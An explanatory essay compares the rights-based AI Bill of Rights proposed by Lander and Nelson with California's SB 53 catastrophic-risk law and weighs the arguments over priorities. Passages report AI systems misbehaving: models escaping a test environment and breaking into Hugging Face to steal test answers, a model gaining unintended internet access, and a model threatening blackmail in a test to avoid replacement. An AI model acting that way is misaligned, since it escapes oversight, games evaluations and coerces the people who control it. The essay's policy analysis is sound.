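# Eric Lander's rights-based approach to AI and the catastrophic-risk approach to AI safety

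## What Lander and Nelson proposed, and what the Blueprint kept

Eric Lander is an American mathematician and geneticist who helped lead the Human Genome Project and was founding director of the Broad Institute, a biomedical research center. From June 2021 to February 2022, he was President Biden's science adviser and directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science. In October 2021, he and his deputy for science and society, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, called for a "bill of rights" to protect Americans from harmful artificial intelligence. He resigned four months later, after a White House investigation into his treatment of staff and before OSTP finished the document he had promised.

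The Lander–Nelson proposal takes a rights-based approach to AI, which starts from what the makers and users of a system owe each person it affects, such as notice, fair treatment, privacy and some way to contest the result. The catastrophic-risk approach, which gained ground in US policy from 2023, starts from whether a system could contribute to a disaster on the scale of mass death, vast damage or a loss of human control. Existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, is the extreme end of that scale. A mortgage program that turns down qualified Black applicants is a central case for the rights-based approach but falls outside the catastrophic-risk approach, which is mainly concerned with systems such as a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, even if that model has never treated anyone unfairly.

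### The article in Wired

Lander and Nelson made their case in "Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World", published in Wired magazine on 8 October 2021. Much of the article describes failures of AI. They traced some of these to training data that leave people out, such as face recognition that leads to wrongful arrests, or health care algorithms that understate the severity of kidney disease in African Americans and so keep patients from getting transplants. Others come from training on past decisions. A hiring tool trained on a company's current employees can reject well-qualified women programmers because they don't resemble the existing staff. A mortgage algorithm can pick up the link between certain zip codes and race, and so perpetuate past housing discrimination. Lander and Nelson also asked whether a smart speaker records children, whether an exam webcam should track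 a student's every move, and whether people are entitled to know why a lender or employer turned them down.

These are all harms of a kind that AI systems already cause to identifiable people. Lander and Nelson spent two sentences on deliberate abuse, and the only abusers they mentioned were "some autocracies" that use AI for state-sponsored oppression. They acknowledged that some of the failings within the United States "may be unintentional", and they blamed unsuitable data, incomplete auditing and a lack of diverse perspectives among the people who build the products. They didn't mention weapons, sabotage or machines that escape human control.

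They leaned on two comparisons. One was with the original Bill of Rights, which Americans adopted to guard against the government they had just created; the new one would guard against powerful technologies. That analogy is looser than it looks. The constitutional amendments restrain the government, while many of the lenders, employers and software vendors behind the harms in the article are private, so a right against them needs a statute or a contract behind it. The other comparison was with pharmaceuticals, cars, children's toys and medical devices, which nobody may sell if they will harm many people. Lander and Nelson did not ask for a licensing agency of the sort that approves drugs, but some of the same thinking shows in the candidate rights they listed, which they called only "possibilities":

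- to know when AI influences a decision touching one's civil rights or liberties, and how;
- to be free from AI that nobody has carefully audited for accuracy, bias and representative data;
- to be free from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance at home, in the community and at work;
- to have meaningful recourse when an algorithm does harm.

They suggested that the federal government refuse to buy products that violate these rights and require its contractors to use compliant technology. An administration can change much of what its agencies buy without waiting for Congress. They also suggested new laws and regulations to fill the gaps, and said states might take similar steps. OSTP opened the consultation that same day with a public request for information on biometrics, which are technologies that identify people or infer things about them, including their emotional states, from faces,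 voices, gestures or heart rates.

### The Stanford talk

A month later, on 9 November 2021, Lander gave the opening keynote at a conference of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, *2021 HAI Fall Conference*, 2021). He went somewhat further there than in print, according to TechTarget's *Biden's top science advisor working on AI bill of rights* (2021). He said OSTP wanted an enforceable bill of rights, and he named litigation as a way to enforce it, alongside government purchasing and new laws. He thought every AI system would ultimately need a real person behind it who could justify its decisions and answer for them. He also admitted that OSTP did not yet know how developers could build systems that complied, and he asked the audience, as "homework", to consider which rights to include and how to make them enforceable.

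TechTarget reported that the project concentrated on systems that make direct judgments about individuals and so affect their benefits and opportunities. A reporter for FedScoop, a government technology news site, wrote that OSTP had chosen this focus over AI's quality, safety or research uses. That contrast is the reporter's paraphrase and does not appear in TechTarget's account of the same talk, in which Lander said that ground rules should reward people who make "safe, effective, fair, equitable products". The paraphrase may well accurately describe what the project left to others, but it is weak evidence that Lander thought safety mattered less.

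Lander was interested in the subject before he took the job. In 2020 he hosted a podcast, *Brave New Planet*. In the episode *What Algorithms Say About You*, transcribed by Metacast, he asked when predictive algorithms should make big decisions about people, and whether those people have a right to know what is inside the black box. Pushkin, the podcast's publisher, gave hiring and criminal sentencing as examples. The 2021 proposal is recognizably an answer to those questions. Another episode, released a week earlier according to Podurama's *Brave New Planet*, dealt with lethal autonomous weapons. In describing that episode, Pushkin asked whether system errors could set off "flash wars".

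That question is the closest Lander is known to have come to the catastrophic-risk approach. He has no known statements about catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. That absence doesn't show what he thinks, and Nelson's later remarks on superintelligence represent only her own views.

### What OSTP published a year later

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on 4 October 2022. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worked on it as an OSTP adviser, told Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that the Wired article had laid out the plan and the Blueprint was the result. Between the two, OSTP held public sessions on topics such as health and criminal justice, collected written responses on biometrics, and met privately with companies and other groups, including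 some high school students. It also negotiated with agencies across the government, some of which tried out the draft guidance on their own problems. He said part of the year was spent making sure that everyone in the government was comfortable with the text.

The Blueprint sets out five principles, and each of the rights floated in 2021 has a successor among them.

| Lander–Nelson proposal, 2021 | The Blueprint, 2022 |
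|---|---|
| Freedom from unaudited AI | Becomes two principles. *Safe and effective systems*: testing before release, monitoring afterwards, independent evaluation. *Algorithmic discrimination protections*: equity assessments during design, tests for disparities between groups |
| Freedom from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance | *Data privacy*: collect only the data a task strictly needs, seek permission, and keep continuous monitoring out of schools, workplaces and housing |
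| Right to know when and how AI influences a decision | *Notice and explanation*: plain-language notice, the name of whoever is responsible, and the reasons for an outcome |
| Meaningful recourse | *Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback*: a chance to opt out "where appropriate", and access to a person who can put errors right |
| Enforcement through purchasing, contractor rules and new law | No binding force |

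The largest change in substance was that the Blueprint made "safe and effective systems" its first principle. In 2021, Lander and Nelson had included accuracy as one item in an audit that was mostly about bias. Under the new principle, developers should look for risks before release, including risks from unintended but foreseeable uses, and should be prepared to withhold or withdraw a system. OSTP added that nobody should design a system with a reasonably foreseeable possibility of endangering a person or a community. Read literally, this would cover a model that helps someone attack a city.

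The drafters probably had nothing like that in mind. Venkatasubramanian summed up the principle for Hendrix as "technology should work". In *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), from the think tank Brookings, Sorelle Friedler, then an assistant director at OSTP, described the thinking behind the document as ordinary software engineering and product safety, with protections put in place before anyone gets hurt so that nobody has to wait for a lawsuit. Alex Engler, who studied AI policy at Brookings, read the principle as a response to people overestimating what AI could do. The worry was about systems that do their job poorly, whereas advocates of the catastrophic-risk approach worry mainly about systems that are too capable, so the word "safe" does not make the new first principle a step toward their position. The order of the principles is not a ranking either,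 since OSTP described the five as overlapping backstops.

The Blueprint applies to automated systems that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. Rights include privacy, voting and protection from discrimination; opportunities include education, housing, credit and jobs; critical services include health care, financial services and government benefits. OSTP deliberately made this test independent of any definition of AI. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that a vendor can call logistic regression (a standard, decades-old statistical method) AI when selling it and deny that it is AI when a regulator asks. He thought the European Union had made "a big mistake" in trying to define the term, and that the government should ask instead who is getting hurt. Engler added in the same conversation that many of the most important models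 in lending and property appraisal are so simple that some people would hardly recognize them as AI.

An old and crude program that screens tenants is therefore in scope, since technical sophistication is not itself a criterion. A drawback of building the test around such decisions is that, as Engler noted in his piece for Brookings, the Blueprint gives "relatively short shrift" to critical infrastructure, most consumer products and online information.

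### The missing teeth

The Blueprint opens with a page of disclaimers. It is non-binding, "does not constitute U.S. government policy", and creates no right enforceable in court. OSTP also wrote that the principles do not limit government agencies' lawful activities, including law enforcement, national security and intelligence work. It added that even telling people an automated system is in use may be inappropriate where this would expose police methods.

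That exemption covers one of the first harms in the Wired article. Jerome Greco, a defense lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York, explained at the Brookings event how police use face recognition without courts reviewing it. Police run an image through the software and put the person it picks out into a photo lineup with others who look similar. A witness, who may be of a different race, chooses the face that seems closest, and police make an arrest. The prosecution then relies on the witness and never presents the software's match as evidence, so the defense gets no hearing on the match and cannot cross-examine anyone about it. Greco said that a statute could give lawyers a way to challenge the software, but the Blueprint is not a statute. Harlan Yu, director of the civil rights and technology group Upturn, told the same audience that he was "extremely troubled" by the exemption. He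 supposed that the Blueprint could not have come out without it, and he still called the document a major step forward.

Critics soon objected that the Blueprint had no legal force. The employers' group HR Policy Association, in *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), pointed out that a "blueprint" for a bill of rights was a step back from what the White House had first called for. The administration answered that others would make it enforceable. According to the White House's launch statement, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), policymakers could "codify these measures into law", and officials quoted in Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) expected agencies to handle enforcement sector by sector.

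Engler thought the "toothless" complaint was misplaced. "OSTP's work was never going to have teeth," he wrote for Brookings, because federal agencies do the real enforcement, and several were already at work. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for instance, had asserted that existing law requires lenders to explain a refusal in simple terms even when an AI system made the decision, which answers much of Lander and Nelson's question about the rejected home loan. Venkatasubramanian, who had worked at OSTP, also said that the office writes neither laws nor regulations, and that its staff could not even talk to regulators without lawyers in the room.

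This defense of OSTP is hard to fault, but it is weaker as a defense of the whole administration. The executive branch largely controlled both purchasing and contractor rules, the tools Lander and Nelson had named in 2021. OSTP's director had also talked publicly about enforcement, so the critics had some basis for expecting it. An approach that relies on agencies also fails where they are unwilling to act. "If the agency doesn't want to do it, you get nothing," Engler said at the Brookings event, where he listed law enforcement, insurance and access to education among the neglected areas. Some agencies also lack the power to act. He told Hendrix that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can act against an employer that uses a biased hiring tool but not against the company that sells it.

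Engler also called the name "a communications error", since people who hear "bill of rights" expect something binding. Nelson, who took over as OSTP's acting director when Lander left, defended it to Stening (2023), in *Renowned tech scholar and ex-Biden official talks AI hype, White House work*. She said the name was deliberate and was meant to convey that Americans do not need another bill of rights, because the rights they have still hold when the technology changes. Lander had made a similar point at Stanford, where he talked about translating the rights people had before AI into a world full of it. Nelson's explanation fits discrimination in hiring or lending well, since civil rights law already forbids it. It fits the rest of the Blueprint less well, and OSTP acknowledged in the document that some of the protections would require new laws or policies.

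## How each approach decides what to regulate

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a good counterpart to the Blueprint because it puts the catastrophic-risk approach into binding law. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. California enacted it in September 2025, it took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the news site Forkast, and it was still in force in late 2026. The Justice Department has a task force for challenging state AI laws in court, and Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* lists SB 53 among its possible targets. But Mondaq's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that the executive order behind this effort does not itself displace any state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless a challenge succeeds.

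The Blueprint is only guidance, so the fair comparison is between the two designs and not between their legal force.

| | The Blueprint (2022) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under the rules | It could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services | Its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it |
| Who is protected | Each person or community the system affects | The public, against single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage |
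| What counts as evidence | Error rates, gaps between groups, performance in real use | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and of the safeguards against them |
| What the developer or user must do | Test the system, give notice, explain outcomes, offer a human alternative | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents to the state |
| What happens after a failure | A person reviews the case and puts it right; the system may come out of use | The developer reports within 15 days; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |

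### Where the designs part ways

Whether the Blueprint applies to an AI system depends on how the system is used. It doesn't apply to a language model that writes birthday poems, but it does once a landlord uses the same model to rank tenants. SB 53 instead applies based on how the developer made the model. The text of the act, archived as AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used the same compute threshold. The act covers developers as soon as they start training such a model, but it places no duties on their customers. The Blueprint is meant for designers, developers and deployers alike, as JD Supra's *White House Publishes Blueprint for AI* notes.

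The amount of computation used to train a model is a rough measure of its danger, but a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can reliably predict the model's abilities. The California legislature told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the act's definitions every year, and to consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. In the act's opening findings, the legislature also acknowledged that smaller models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and might then need separate legislation.

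The threshold settles only which models are covered. What their developers have to guard against is "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must be doing one of the following:

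- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity and information that people can already get elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, so a model that caused billions in stock market losses would not meet the test on those losses alone.

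The Blueprint is worded to protect individuals. *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering on Technology* (Nelson, 2022), the speech that launched it, puts all five principles in terms of "you": the systems you use should work, you should know when one is in use, you should be able to opt out. SB 53 protects people as members of a population, and it gives a personal right only to employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents at frontier developers. They can sue an employer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger. Everyone else has to rely on the attorney general, the only one who can seek the act's civil penalties.

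The duties are heaviest for a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose annual revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework describing how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside evaluators. It also sets its own thresholds for what counts as a dangerous capability. The state can penalize it for failing to follow its own framework, among other violations, so the company has a lot of influence over the standard by which it will be judged. A smaller frontier developer must still publish basic facts about each model and report incidents, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

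SB 53 only penalizes bad paperwork, late reports, misleading statements and broken promises. A company that followed its framework, published everything on time and reported a disaster within 15 days would owe nothing under the law for the disaster itself. The early disputes are about alleged failures of this kind. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, and OpenAI rejected the allegation (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In September the Midas Project similarly complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

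A person harmed in an incident may never learn that the developer reported it. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only an anonymized annual summary. The Blueprint, by contrast, puts notice to the affected person first, because people have to know about a decision before they can contest it.

### Two calculations

Two invented cases, offered purely as illustrations, show how far apart the tests are in practice.

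In the first example, an employer puts 400 applicants through an AI hiring tool, 200 from each of two groups. The tool selects 60 people from one group (30%) and 36 from the other (18%), so the ratio of the selection rates is 18/30 = 0.6. Under the federal employment guidelines in the 2024 edition of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) regulations, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". To reach 0.8, the tool would have needed to select 48 people from the second group, 12 more than it did. The guidelines allow for small samples in which a gap could easily be luck, but that would not help this employer, because if applicants from both groups had the same chance of selection, a gap this large would occur only about once in 200 tries.

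The four-fifths ratio is only a starting point for deciding whether an employer has broken discrimination law, though Raghavan and Kim (2026) observe that many people who build fairness tools refer to it as a measure of compliance. Under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, a complainant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparity. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 is therefore under pressure to justify the tool, but a good justification can defeat the claim.

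The four-fifths guideline may soon be withdrawn. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that liability based on effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race, and that the law should reach only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). But the federal government's personnel office dropped the guidelines from its own rules on 31 July, according to NT Lakis, and the EEOC has sent its plan to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.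 The final rule was planned for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. No report of a final rule had appeared by early December, so the four-fifths guideline was apparently still in place. The three-step test would survive the guideline's withdrawal because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

This dispute affects the rights-based approach well beyond one ratio. Lander and Nelson give the example of a hiring tool that rejects qualified women, though no one intended to discriminate. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, such a tool would be presumed job-related, and the rejected women would have a hard time rebutting that presumption. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, takes the opposite view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She calls disparate-impact law crucial and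 says the right question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

In the second illustration, a developer trains a model with 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 2×10^13 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The total is

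6 × 10^12 × 2×10^13 = 1.2×10^26 operations,

which is 20% above SB 53's threshold. With 1.6×10^13 tokens, the developer would have used 9.6×10^25 operations and stayed just below. It could not relax, however, because the act also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and error). Another 5×10^24 operations of that would take the model over the line.

Neither number applies to the other case. No one has used the large model to select or reject applicants, so it has no selection rates to compare. The hiring tool could be a simple statistical program that runs on a laptop and uses far fewer than 10^26 operations. If the vendor had built the tool on the large model, SB 53 would cover the model but still not the bias, because rejecting a qualified applicant is not on the act's list of dangerous conduct and causes no deaths.

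### Three hard cases

Those examples are easy to sort because each sits at the center of one approach. Other cases fit one or both badly.

Suppose a teenager dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, and the family believes the chatbot encouraged it. Although this is as serious as harm to one person gets, it falls well short of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The act's figure of 50 applies to a single incident, so even a hundred such deaths in separate homes would not meet the definition. The act's reporting rules do cover "loss of control of a frontier model causing death," even if only one person dies. But a chatbot that gives a harmful reply in an ordinary conversation is not obviously out of control, and its model may be below the act's threshold for frontier models.

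The Blueprint does better here, though by less than one might expect. Most of its protections apply when a system makes a decision about someone, and this chatbot made none. The teenager presumably knew it was a machine and could have stopped using it, so notice and a right to opt out would have added little. The safety principle does help, because it covers harm from foreseeable but unintended uses, as does the idea that a user should be able to reach a human being. Neither document would compensate the family, who would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit, but SB 53 does expressly leave such remedies in place.

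If a government uses a frontier model for mass surveillance, SB 53 covers the model's developer but not the surveillance, unless the surveillance leads to mass casualties or enormous property damage. Even then, the exclusion for lawful federal activity could apply. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The public would get little more than the developer's report on the model, which must list any generally applicable restrictions on its use and so might reveal whether the company forbids surveillance.

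Surveillance should be the Blueprint's strongest case, since freedom from pervasive surveillance was on Lander and Nelson's list from the start. But OSTP exempted lawful police and intelligence work, so the Blueprint is firmer about surveillance by employers than by intelligence agencies. Both the Blueprint and SB 53 make exceptions for lawful government conduct, and neither settles what is lawful. A different version of the catastrophic-risk approach might do more, because it could count a surveillance state that became impossible to remove as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. SB 53 counts deaths and dollars, which are much easier to measure than lost freedom.

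The remaining case had no victim. OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The unreleased model had made no decision about anyone's job, loan or benefits, so there was nobody to notify or compensate, and a rights-based regulator would have had no complaint to investigate. The event mattered because of what a more capable or less contained model might do.

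SB 53 was designed to address events like this. A large developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES), describes a confidential channel for these summaries. But the event itself was probably not reportable, because merely getting online would not be enough. Apart from incidents that cause actual harm, the act requires a report only when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

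An earlier incident makes that reading more plausible. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that about 700 AI agents joined the attack, essentially to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, and the public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators instead. If a successful attack on another company fell below the threshold, limited internet access very likely did too. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*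 (Constantin, 2026).

### Could the Blueprint's safety principle cover frontier models?

The Blueprint's weakness in the OpenAI case may be a matter of emphasis, since its first principle is about safety and never mentions decisions. The White House's *Safe and Effective Systems*, which sets out that principle, calls for testing and the withdrawal of unsafe systems, and rules out designs with a "reasonably foreseeable possibility" of endangering a person or community.

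There is a good argument that the safety principle in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already covers frontier models. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a biological attack is using it in an unintended but foreseeable way, and the people in the attacker's city are a community in danger. The principle has no compute threshold, so it would also cover a small model with one very dangerous skill, which SB 53 would miss. Although the principle isn't binding, it is also stricter about the outcome. SB 53 is binding but doesn't require a developer to hold back a dangerous model. The developer only has to explain how it reviews risks when deciding whether to deploy, and then follow what it wrote.

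The Blueprint's remedy also suits AI. In 2026, OpenAI described how one of its models, built to work alone for very long periods, behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had missed. Staff noticed the behavior because they were monitoring a limited internal trial. They paused access, wrote new tests and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access. Monitoring a system and taking it out of use when problems appear is very close to what the Blueprint recommends.

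One argument against applying the White House framework to catastrophic risks is that its scope would become too broad. A model that might help cause a pandemic could meet the "meaningfully impact" test, since a pandemic affects rights, opportunities and services, but if the test is read that broadly, almost any technology would qualify. Under the safety principle, developers should also test a system against its intended use and the standards of its domain, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no single domain. As Venkatasubramanian's summary showed, the principle was a response to worries about products that don't work.

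A deeper flaw in the wording about foreseeable danger is that it sets no level of risk. It is reasonably foreseeable that someone will hurt another person with the help of any capable model, as with any car. The wording would therefore rule out every capable model if taken literally, and very little if taken loosely. SB 53's definition is narrower, and arguably too narrow, but developers can at least tell which outcomes they have to prevent, because it sets figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion, lists the dangerous conduct it covers, and excludes information already in public.

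On balance, the argument for coverage succeeds for the release of a frontier model. A regulator could use the safety principle to justify keeping a dangerous model off the market, if a legislature gave the principle legal force and somebody supplied the list of dangers and the acceptable level of risk that it lacks. The argument is much less convincing for what happens before release. The Blueprint treats testing as the safe stage, when developers find problems before anyone can get hurt, but testing a frontier model can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which explains a two-week pause in some of its training in August 2026, acknowledges that the risks of internal development and testing grow with a model's capabilities. The Hugging Face break-in happened during such a test, and a rule requiring more testing before deployment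 would not have prevented it.

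## The arguments for putting present harms or catastrophe first

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers working on AI's dangers objected that the letter played up speculative risks and ignored harm the industry was already doing, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024). In May, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a shorter statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

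Lander had left office more than a year before then. Nelson did join the dispute, and her position does not fully match either side's.

Bristow and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how likely people think it is that developers will build autonomous systems nobody can control. Some think this will eventually happen, while others think the odds are negligible for the foreseeable future. But several of the arguments about priorities don't depend on that estimate, and some of them can be tested.

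### Distraction

The critics' best-known argument is simple:

1. Public and political attention is limited.
2. Talk of extinction uses it up.
3. Therefore present harms go neglected.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present problems. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called such talk a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said it "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

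Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the second premise in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

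If extinction talk distracts people, the first group should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5 scale) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10 scale) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur (1–10 scale) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

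Only one result suggests that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger Study 3. Only the +0.18 effect was clearly significant after the same correction. The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point out of five, but participants still thought immediate harms more likely.

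This is good evidence against the claim that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about whether these dangers compete for limited attention. A survey respondent can rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas a legislator who spends a hearing on bioweapons can't spend the same hearing on tenant screening. Five headlines are also very different from years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of related research, likewise treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators as an open question.

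The better argument that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms is about what companies and governments fund. In July 2023, Lazar and Nelson pointed out in *AI safety on whose terms?* that big AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most advanced models. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that one budget shrank because the other grew.

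Swoboda and colleagues answer that politicians kept working on present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias and fraud. They also cite evidence that AI ethics groups kept their funding. Uuk has a stake in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but these government actions are public record. The question remains unsettled because nobody has shown what legislators or funders would have done without the extinction debate.

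Talk of extinction may not hold the public's attention for long. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue that such talk has failed to produce sustained public mobilization, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, that is awkward for campaigners on both sides, because talk of extinction would neither crowd out much concern for present harms nor build much support for preventing a catastrophe.

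### Speculation

Another argument is that regulators should deal with documented harms before conjectural ones. On this view, wrongful arrests and biased rejections come first because they are documented, while an AI catastrophe is conjecture. *Nature*'s editors took roughly this position in June 2023, when they contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with "actual risks". A *Washington Post* article the following month called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk".

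That was a reasonable description of much of the literature in 2023. One of its most famous examples was a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips kills everyone, because people might switch it off and their bodies contain useful atoms.

The evidence for catastrophic risk is now considerably better. In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons such as pathogens. In one of the company's tests, the model read fictional emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the result shows what a model may do under those conditions, but not how often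 it would do so in ordinary use.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is harder to discount, because OpenAI's models broke into a real company's servers. These events show that frontier models can do dangerous things and sometimes pursue a goal by means their developers never wanted, but they do not show that extinction is likely. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a skeptical reply to two prominent predictions of doom, divides the standard argument into three steps: AI improves itself explosively, becomes superintelligent, and turns out to have goals that are lethal to humans. The Hugging Face attack is relevant only to the last step, and only partly, because the models broke in to cheat on a test, people found out, and nobody died.

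Still, the catastrophic-risk approach doesn't depend on the risk of extinction. SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which an unsupervised cyberattack on a hospital network or a power grid could plausibly reach. The label "purely hypothetical" is out of date for catastrophes on this scale. Evidence supports a few of the steps in the case for extinction risk, but the rest rely on argument.

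The rights-based approach also can't fully accept the other premise, that documented harms come first. OSTP wanted developers to test systems before anyone got hurt, the way companies test drugs and cars. A regulator who waits for victims before acting abandons that principle, even for present harms.

### Severity

The main argument for putting catastrophe first starts from what is at stake:

1. The worse a possible loss, the less likely it needs to be before it deserves serious attention.
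2. AI could cause a loss that is total and irreversible.
3. The chance of this is not negligible.
4. Therefore preventing it should come before preventing harms that people can recover from.

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, calls the first premise "big bang, low bar". In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he illustrates it with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather would make its seals fail. For AI that threatens all of humanity, he suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

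Even a small chance of catastrophe can mean many expected deaths, but the total depends heavily on the probability assumed. A one-in-10-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as extinction from human-level AI at 5%, which amounts to 400 million. The second total is 500,000 times the first, and researchers cannot determine by experiment which is closer to the truth.

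Critics therefore object that the probabilities are too unreliable to use. Price replies that risk managers always work with rough and contested numbers. NASA's managers aimed for a *Challenger* failure rate of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the rate at about one in 100, and somebody still had to decide whether to launch. He also considers Pascal's mugging, the worry that anyone could forbid anything by imagining a large enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny, but this relies on the same estimates the critics distrust. He also acknowledges that the *Challenger* engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet built the AI in question.

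The reply justifies paying attention to catastrophic risk, but it doesn't show that catastrophe should come first, and Price doesn't argue that it should. He wants a research community that works on both kinds of risk. Putting catastrophe first requires the further assumption that regulators should minimize expected losses, and the rights-based approach has a more basic objection to that assumption.

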